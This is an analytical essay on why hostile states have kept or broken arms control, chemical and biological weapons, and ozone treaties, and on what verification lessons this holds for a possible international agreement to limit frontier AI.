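They also let each other's inspectors into their territory. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and could visit former bases at short notice. The United States also kept inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Urals for thirteen years, because the first stage of a permitted missile, the SS-25, looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They checked what left the factory and X-rayed some of the containers. Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a plant in Utah.

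The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 used the same methods for long-range weapons. Downs and colleagues put its cuts at about 30 per cent of missiles and bombers and 40 per cent of warheads, though the counting rules left out some weapons on bombers. They doubt that the treaty changed as much as these figures suggest, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing and its successor states would hardly have kept building weapons at the Soviet rate without the treaty. They liken crediting START with the full reduction to crediting NATO with the whole difference between Germany's behaviour during the Second World War and after it.

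### Had Soviet values changed by then?

START is poor evidence about governments with opposed values, because Moscow's values had arguably moved closer to Washington's. The Soviet Union held partly competitive elections in 1989 and gave up the Communist Party's monopoly of power in 1990. Russia made most of the reductions in the 1990s, when it had an elected president and wanted to join Western institutions.

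The INF Treaty is harder to explain away. When it was signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union was still a one-party state with no contested national elections, and it had more than 100,000 troops in Afghanistan, where the United States was supplying their opponents with anti-aircraft missiles. The treaty also counts against Colin Gray's paradox, because the two sides were still fighting through allies when they signed it. Yet Gorbachev had already begun to say that neither superpower could be secure unless the other was, and had loosened censorship at home. His ideas about security had changed a great deal before Soviet political institutions did. That change may have been enough to make the treaty possible, and it was closer to a shared aversion to nuclear war than to a shared belief in democracy.

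New START is a better test because the two countries' values diverged while it was in force. Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and required inspections and regular data exchanges. Russia became steadily more authoritarian, annexed Crimea in 2014 and was on very bad terms with Washington by February 2018, when the limits took full effect. Both countries still met them on time. Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in September 2016, which the treaty still allowed, and cut this to 1,444 by the deadline.

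The treaty did not require especially deep cuts, however. When it came into force in 2011, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads, already slightly below the limit. The United States had 1,800, so it had to cut about 14 per cent. Neither could have gained much by cheating, because a hundred extra warheads make little difference to a country that can already destroy its enemy.

### Withdrawals and one serious breach

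The United States and Russia both helped to dismantle this system. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019 because it judged that they no longer served its national security. Both exits were lawful, since it gave the required six months' notice each time. They count against the view that only authoritarian governments drop arms control when it becomes inconvenient. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties, including START, the ABM Treaty and the Washington treaty, and found that their drafters mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave, and that none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

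The INF withdrawal followed a Russian breach. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. American intelligence officials later said Russia had disguised the tests by first flying the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a weapon meant for ships, and then a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, several years before the tests began. Inspectors might not have found a new missile anyway, since they could visit only declared sites.

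The United States tried talks for years, then sanctioned two Russian companies, and finally withdrew from the treaty. By then Russia had deployed the missile. Withdrawing freed the United States to build similar weapons but took nothing from Russia, the kind of weak response Fred Iklé had warned about.

New START broke down over US support for Ukraine, a dispute outside the treaty. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023 and demanded that the United States end that support. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by doing the same. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US government found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, though it thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small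 number" during parts of 2024.

For three years, during the largest war in Europe since 1945, two hostile governments kept roughly to a ceiling although neither could inspect the other's arsenal. Part of the reason must be that breaking it would have been expensive and the other side could have responded. The Federation estimates that Russia could eventually add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could slowly double the 400 warheads on its ICBMs and add 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months. It could load its bombers within days or weeks.

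### Since New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Six days after the treaty ended, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Trump wanted a new and better treaty. His officials said it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and address the growth of China's arsenal.

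Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China had about 600 warheads by July and was producing more. No treaty limits them. Beijing's position in February was that the two largest nuclear powers had to make cuts first. It had broken off nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have begun a large build-up, but the Americans have prepared for one. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force will do both if ordered. The Pentagon also began reviewing nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argued in August that Trump's team had talked about negotiations with Russia and China without taking meaningful steps to start them. The association campaigns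 for arms control and opposes the tactical weapons the administration wants to add.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits, but that Xi did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it halted its build-up. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds to expect formal talks,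 either with the United States alone or with China as well, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

All three leaders have endorsed avoiding nuclear war, but they have no agreement on how many weapons to keep. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow usually negotiated about nuclear arms separately from their other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is probably no longer possible, because Russia and China both want the wider relationship to change first. Supporters of the enforcement view like linking issues, since it gives each side more to threaten. But with issues linked, a war in Ukraine or an arms sale to Taiwan can end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

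### What statistics can add

Case histories leave open whether the treaties changed anything. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to answer that question for the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). All but five of the treaty's members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members do seek them less often than other states, but perhaps only because states that want them refuse to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore controlled for an estimate of each government's general willingness to make treaty commitments. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons.

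The result is evidence against the idea that arms control treaties only record what states would have done anyway. It cannot rule that out, because a government might join treaties readily in general and also have private reasons for wanting or not wanting this particular weapon. The treaty also requires most of its members to forgo something they do not have and could not easily build, which is a different kind of bargain from limiting a rival's main weapon.

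Other studies test whether some kinds of government are better at keeping their commitments. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) studied military alliances in wartime and found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon their allies. So were major powers, and states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments with a strong rule of law were more likely to keep a commitment on currency restrictions, but that democracy in itself did not help. Both studies examine the traits of individual states, but the values view is about how similar the parties are, and two dictatorships can be similar without being reliable.

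Great powers have agreed on too few arms limits to properly test whether shared values help states keep them. Even if like-minded states kept 80 per cent of such limits and rivals kept 50 per cent, researchers would need about 40 agreements of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Washington and Moscow have signed fewer than ten agreements on the size of their nuclear forces. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that such agreements are scarce because the monitoring that would reassure one side can expose the other to attack.

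### Keeping old limits and agreeing on new ones

Governments with opposed political systems stayed largely within arms limits that they could have broken, both under New START from 2014 to 2026 and for most of the ABM Treaty's first fifteen years. This is evidence against the view that restraint requires shared political values. But the deepest treaties date from the few years when Soviet leaders were changing their minds about security, and Washington and Moscow have agreed on no new limit since 2010. Better relations seem to have mattered more for making deep agreements than for keeping existing ones. That is discouraging for an AI slowdown, because no limit exists yet.

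The enforcement view explains why limits survived between hostile states better than the other views do. Each side could always build more if the other did, and Lavrov's offer in February 2026 contained little besides that threat. The view also explains why SALT was shallow. It explains less well why Washington did very little for years about a breach it knew of, or why the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under INF when it faced no new threat. Gorbachev accepted those terms because he wanted to get rid of the missiles and the expense of the rivalry.

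Openness and discussion worked well in the 1970s, when the commission in Geneva could settle misunderstandings and minor delays. They could not stop the Krasnoyarsk radar or the Russian cruise missile, but satellites and other intelligence revealed both in time to respond. Cheating on nuclear arms was slow to bring an advantage because each side kept thousands of warheads that no radar or new missile could neutralize. A government that discovers a secret AI project may have no comparable reserve.

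## Do bans on chemical and biological weapons survive cheating?

Governments have repeatedly broken the ban on poison gas since 1925, and few countries have had a reserve like the nuclear powers' to protect them if an enemy cheats. Most states have kept the ban anyway, and in the 1990s they made it much stricter.

In the Geneva Protocol of June 1925, governments promised not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. Gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million more in the First World War. The Protocol did not ban making or storing these weapons, and it provided for no inspectors or penalties. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it, so in practice they promised only not to use it first. Japan ratified the Protocol only in 1970, and the United States only in 1975.

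Italy broke its promise in December 1935, when its aircraft began dropping mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. But in the Second World War, the British, German and Soviet armies all had large stocks of gas and, apart from a few small incidents, never used it in the fighting across Europe. Their governments shared no political values, and Germany was murdering millions of people in gas chambers at the time.

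### Retaliation, unready armies and taboo

Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies lacked, but in 1943 a chemist told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill asked planners for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would help Britain, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against using gas, partly because Germany would retaliate.

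The political scientist Jeffrey Legro saw a gap in this explanation. Britain and Germany could also expect retaliation for bombing cities and for sinking merchant ships without warning, but they did both. Germany had accepted a 1936 rule that a submarine must get a merchant crew to safety before sinking its ship, but a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* on the day Britain entered the war. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Legro traced the difference to the beliefs and habits of the armed forces. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing, and the German navy had built its submarines to attack shipping. Neither army thought much of gas, which depends on the wind and slows the soldiers who use it. Both kept it for retaliation and were poorly prepared to use it first. When British commanders planned in 1940 to spray gas on any German troops who landed on the beaches, they had little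 of it ready.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price, another political scientist, gives a moral and historical explanation of why armies had not adopted gas as they had adopted other horrible weapons. States had banned gas shells at The Hague in 1899, before any army had used them, and the ban helped to set gas apart. Even after 1918, leaders treated using gas as a political decision that needed a special excuse. Franklin Roosevelt said in 1943 that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, though the United States had not ratified the Protocol. On this account, the taboo partly caused the unreadiness that Legro describes, since officers don't build careers on a weapon that their governments will probably never let them use.

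The cases in which only one side had gas help to separate these explanations. Italy and Japan used it against enemies who could not retaliate in kind, as the retaliation view predicts. Price argues that Europeans applied the rule less strictly to peoples they considered uncivilised. That would support the view that restraint depends on a common culture, but it does not fit the Eastern Front. Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as racially inferior and starved enormous numbers of Soviet prisoners to death, yet they did not use gas in the major battles, which a taboo among equals cannot explain. But American forces did not use gas in the Pacific either, even in 1945, when Japan could barely have retaliated. Fear of retaliation seems to have mattered most in Europe, with the taboo and the armies' dislike of gas making it easier for leaders to refuse.

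### Iraq's attacks on Iran

Iraq had been a party to the Protocol since 1931. It began using mustard gas heavily against Iranian troops in 1983, and in 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. UN investigators confirmed both that year. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq as the user until 1986, and it imposed no sanctions. The United States feared an Iranian victory and kept giving Iraq intelligence about Iranian forces. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

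This bore out Fred Iklé's doubts about punishment. Iran was too weak to punish Iraq, and the countries that could have wanted Iraq to survive the war. When Iraq faced an American-led coalition in 1991, it had chemical weapons but did not use them. The United States had nuclear weapons and had threatened severe consequences.

The war had some effect on the rules. Western companies had sold Iraq many of the ingredients, so in 1985 a group of mostly Western governments began coordinating their export controls. Negotiators in Geneva, who had discussed a complete ban for years, finished one in 1992.

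### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and has 193 members. Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and must destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. Because a list of banned substances would soon be out of date, negotiators defined the weapons by their purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students by the World Federation of United Nations Associations, explains that any chemical meant for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the Convention's lists.

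A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons and the factories that made them. It also declares civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors count the weapons, watch their destruction and routinely visit civilian plants.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. For anywhere else, a member can demand a challenge inspection on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host may hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then answer the inspectors' questions some other way.

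No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the Convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have done so in 2018 before bombing suspected Syrian sites. Governments are understandably reluctant. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks malicious or badly informed, and it may have revealed what its spies know. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Governments could be similarly reluctant under an AI agreement that required an accusation before inspectors could visit an undeclared data centre. Random or routine visits would avoid that embarrassment because no government would have to accuse another.

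Members also restrict trade with states that stay out. Since 2000 they have had to deny those states certain chemicals that have commercial uses but can also serve as weapons or their ingredients. American chemical companies estimated in 1997 that they could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify. But the restrictions apply only to outsiders, so a government that joins and then cheats can go on trading.

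### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA. The table gives approximate figures for five of these countries. The other three are Iraq, Libya and a country widely believed to be South Korea.

| | Declared stockpile (tonnes) | Destruction completed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 | 2017 |
| United States | 28,000 | 2023 |
| Syria | 1,300 | 2016 |
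| India | 1,000 | 2009 |
| Albania | 16 | 2007 |

The Convention gave its original members until April 2007 to destroy the most dangerous weapons, with a possible extension of five years. Russia and the United States missed even the extended deadline. By April 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia less than two-thirds. Residents near some American depots had opposed incinerators, so the army had to develop other methods, and Russia was short of money. Rather than treat both as violators, the other members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let them finish under closer reporting.

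Foreign governments also helped Russia pay to destroy its chemical weapons. The United States provided about $1 billion, mainly for a plant at Shchuchye, near the Urals, and Germany and others supported work elsewhere. Congress held back some American money for several years, partly because it doubted that Russia had declared everything. This managerial programme of aid and patience got rid of tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve and blister agents. It suited these weapons because they were stored in guarded depots, where a delay of eleven years gave nobody a military advantage.

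This cooperation may not have been deep, because Washington and Moscow were already moving toward disarmament before the Convention. In 1985, Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its older chemical weapons. In 1990, the two governments agreed to reduce their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each, though the deal never took effect. The Convention lowered the target to zero and let foreign inspectors confirm the result.

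The declared stockpiles do not include the shells that Japan's army abandoned in China in 1945. At the members' annual conference in November, the Chinese delegation complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying them, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

### Syria under Assad and afterwards

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. Bashar al-Assad then accepted a US-Russian plan, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union contributed to the trust fund for the mission that followed. Ships took the declared chemicals out of Syria in 2014, while the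 civil war continued.

Assad had not declared all of Syria's chemical weapons programme. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) describes twelve years of gaps and inconsistencies. Inspectors had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration and resolved only 7. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. If all of them were, Syria had declared about a fifth of the locations.

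Syrian forces also kept using gas. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack came from. Investigators have confirmed no Syrian sarin attack since then, but the air force dropped chlorine on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. American, British and French forces bombed Syria after the Douma attack.

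Russia protected Assad at the United Nations, where in late 2017 it vetoed an extension for the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying the attackers. The OPCW's members, who have no veto, voted the next June to have the organisation identify them itself. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the OPCW had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights.

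The members had never taken away a state's vote before, but losing it did Assad little harm. A government that bombs its own towns is unlikely to give up a secret arsenal to recover a vote in The Hague. OPCW's *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)* (2024) recounts that in November 2023 the members went further and recommended collective measures against Syria. Neither step led Syria to open its hidden sites.

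Syria's suspected chemical weapons sites opened to inspectors after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. From March 2025 to May 2026, OPCW teams visited more than 20 of them and interviewed former weapons experts. The new authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents. The inspectors found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, and in May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and in March threats forced the teams out of the country for several weeks.

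On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights to reward its cooperation, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure on the Council's list first, and in May the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none. But in November 2025 the members had authorized the Council to consider progress, while insisting that this set no precedent. The work has continued, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

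The threat of force in 2013 got 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria, whose government shared no aversion to using them. This case could refute even the weakest version of the values view, although Assad kept the bargain only in part. Once the threat had passed, he could again cheat at little risk. A wish to end Syria's isolation explains the later change under Ahmed al-Sharaa, the former insurgent who now governs the country, more simply than the values view does. The day before the Council's vote, Washington announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

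### Russia's poisonings and the war in Ukraine

Nobody could threaten Russia with air strikes. According to the British government, Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal survived, but that summer a discarded bottle of the poison killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The OPCW (2018) found that the bottle's contents were 97 to 98 per cent nerve agent.

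More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian officials. In 2019 the Convention's members, including Russia, added Novichok agents to its lists. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. Meduza's *OPCW member countries urge Russia to disclose information on Navalny's poisoning* (2020) reports that only 56 of the 193 members condemned the attack.

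Navalny recovered but died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) also expressed their concern that Russia "did not destroy all of its chemical weapons". In 2017 the OPCW had confirmed only that Russia had destroyed the weapons it declared. Moscow called the accusation absurd and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*. That argument is weak because the Convention covers any toxic chemical used to poison someone.

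In Ukraine the accusations mostly concern tear gas. Police may use it, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. Two more reports in 2025 had similar results. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the last of them did not identify who had used it. In July 2025, however, the Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russian troops routinely used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in high doses, to drive soldiers out of cover and then shoot them (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine*, 2025).

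Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026. It counted 14,000 cases, and the OPCW confirmed that its methods met OPCW technical standards (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Moscow accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals too.

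The punishments have been mild compared with what Russia was already suffering for the invasion. Britain imposed sanctions on Russian troops and two defence ministry research centres, and in November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. Russia was already under thousands of sanctions, so it has little reason to fear a few more.

Even so, there is no public evidence that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield. It may fear a stronger Western response, have few left, or see little use for them. Its denials suggest that some taboo survives, although denying a breach has almost no downside.

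### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons altogether in 1972, twenty years before they did the same for chemical ones. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and was already destroying its stocks. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised not to develop, make or keep such weapons, but they set up no inspections and no organisation like the OPCW. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself.

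The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three custodians, along with Britain and the United States. It greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty came into force in 1975, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but outsiders learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

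Some people in the Soviet program believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he was convinced of this until he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. Without inspections, neither government had a good way to reassure the other. But Alibek was only one official, and Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

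Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of companies and of its own biodefence work without catching cheats. The Convention still has no inspectors.

### How much difference inspections made

Inspections did not stop Moscow from cheating on chemical weapons, but it cheated on a much smaller scale than it did on biological weapons, where there were no inspectors. Its secret biological programme had a workforce the size of a town. Under the chemical treaty, it destroyed 40,000 tonnes of weapons, and what it is accused of keeping seems to be enough for assassinations. A biological programme that large would have been much harder to hide if inspectors had had the right to visit Biopreparat's factories.

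But Moscow's situation had also changed between 1975, when the Soviet Union was a closed superpower, and the late 1990s, when Russia was poor, had independent newspapers and wanted Western money. Its government might have destroyed much of the chemical stockpile for the money alone. The Soviet government had hidden work on both kinds of weapon, developing Novichok agents in the same decades as it ran the biological programme.

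Biological weapons are also easier to hide than chemical ones. An army needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of gas, and the shells and bombs that hold it take up a lot of space. A biologist can keep a deadly culture in a small freezer and grow more within weeks, using equipment that a vaccine factory would own anyway. This was one reason negotiators left inspections out of the 1972 treaty. The difficulty of checking for biological weapons may therefore explain both the lack of inspectors and some of the cheating.

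Syria offers a better comparison, because it involved one government, one treaty and one kind of weapon. Inspectors verified the destruction of every production facility that Assad declared, but for more than a decade they could not find out what had happened at most of the undeclared locations. They were much better at confirming that a known stockpile was gone than at finding a hidden one. Inspectors would face both tasks with frontier AI, because training a model takes buildings full of chips, but a copy of the finished model fits on a few hard drives.

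## Why did unlike states comply with the ozone treaty?

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has no inspectorate like the OPCW's. Governments report their own figures, and for many years few people could have detected a false report. Yet every UN member, including North Korea, has joined, and together they have cut their use of the main chemicals the treaty set out to eliminate by about 99 per cent.

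Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, would drift upwards and destroy this ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The Soviet Union signed that December, three weeks after the INF Treaty.

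### How the treaty works

In 1987 the members agreed only to halve their CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 they agreed to eliminate them, and later tightened the rules on HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many uses but also damage ozone. These are the final deadlines, apart from small exemptions for essential uses and repairs.

| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
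|---|---|---|
| Halons (used to fight fires) | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| HCFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

The treaty limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot comply by closing its factories and buying CFCs abroad. Members can bring a deadline forward by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries, and the new date binds all members without ratification. Before voting, members take advice from industry experts and regulators on whether substitutes are ready (Barrett 2009, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*). A company that invented a substitute could therefore expect governments to ban the chemical it replaced.

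Since 1990, industrialised countries have paid developing ones the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra expense of doing without the banned chemicals. The money goes through the Multilateral Fund, whose governing committee has an equal number of members from each group. Industrialised countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009, and the fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

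Members may not trade the controlled chemicals, or products that contain them, such as refrigerators, with countries outside the treaty. They also considered banning trade in goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which would have covered many electronics, but experts judged this impracticable. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

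A ten-member Implementation Committee examines suspected breaches, including those that governments report about themselves. It can recommend help, a warning or the suspension of privileges under the treaty, and the full membership decides. Victor, in *Enforcing International Law*, argues that this procedure is weak because governments designed it after agreeing on most of the limits. By then, countries that feared strong enforcement knew which limits they might be held accountable for breaking and would accept only a mild procedure.

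### What China and India asked for

Neither China nor India signed the treaty in 1987. Together they had more than a third of the world's people but used only a few per cent of its CFCs, and both expected to use far more as their citizens bought refrigerators. India was planning to expand production, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Both governments objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused.

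Developing countries wanted money and access to the technology for making substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, much of which a few Western companies owned. Victor reports that a coalition led by India refused to strengthen the treaty in 1990 unless the others created a fund. The United States had opposed this because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it gave way shortly before the treaty's members met in London. The members gave the Fund $160 million for its first three years and promised to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined.

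India also wanted developing countries' duties to depend on payment. The members compromised by acknowledging that these countries' capacity to comply would depend on money and technology from the other members. If a developing country gives notice that the help is inadequate, nobody can use the non-compliance procedure against it until the members have met to decide what to do. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The Fund eventually agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories.

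None of this required the parties' political beliefs to converge. When China joined, Western governments were still sanctioning it over the killings around Tiananmen Square two years earlier.

### Did the treaty ask for much?

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) used two game-theory models to examine what a treaty can achieve when no outside authority can enforce it. In both models, a treaty among many countries could achieve little more than those countries would have achieved separately. Downs and colleagues quote Barrett's conclusion that the Montreal Protocol "may not have increased global net benefits substantially", and add that most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it.

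In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch (1994) examined the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. If each government had acted alone and provided only as much ozone protection as it wanted, richer countries should have cut more. National income and two measures of preferences did explain most of the variation in cuts, so Sandler and Murdoch suggested that the treaty might be more symbolic than cooperative. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) is a later version with the same conclusion.

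American estimates from the time also suggest that some countries needed little persuading. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the original treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. Even if no other country acted, the estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion. A government that believed those figures would have gained by cutting CFCs whatever the others did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

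The statistical evidence is weaker than it first looked. Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good?*, found that many of the emissions figures in the 1997 study were estimates, which overstated the cuts. The estimation method alone seems to have created the link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures that governments had reported to the United Nations, the results no longer supported a simple rise in cuts with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers in the 1980s could only have responded to the data they had. That is a fair defence of the data as a record of what governments believed about each other, but the study also needed accurate figures for what each country had actually cut.

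*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that CFC production would have tripled within fifty years if each country had acted alone.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different periods. Halving CFC use required little of the United States, which had already banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. Ending it by 1996 required more. China and India's use was growing, so ending it by 2010 was a large departure from their plans, and a study of cuts in the late 1980s doesn't cover that change.

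### When joining starts to pay

Barrett later gave the treaty much more credit, mainly because of trade. In *Environment and Statecraft*, he counts it among the few treaties that succeed. He explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cutting pollution can be a prisoner's dilemma, while joining the treaty is a different game. If members restrict trade with outsiders, each country prefers to join once enough others have.

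Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 identical countries, that each can save 6 by staying outside a treaty, and that trade between any two is worth 0.2 to each. Members trade only with each other, so a country loses its trade with members if it stays out and its trade with non-members if it joins. When 64 others have joined, a country loses 12.8 in trade by staying out and 7 by joining. The difference, 5.8, is less than the 6 it saves by staying out. When 65 others have joined, the difference is 6.2, so the country does better by joining. Each new member increases the loss from staying out, so the rest join too. If fewer than 65 others have joined, a country does better outside, so members leave and the treaty collapses.

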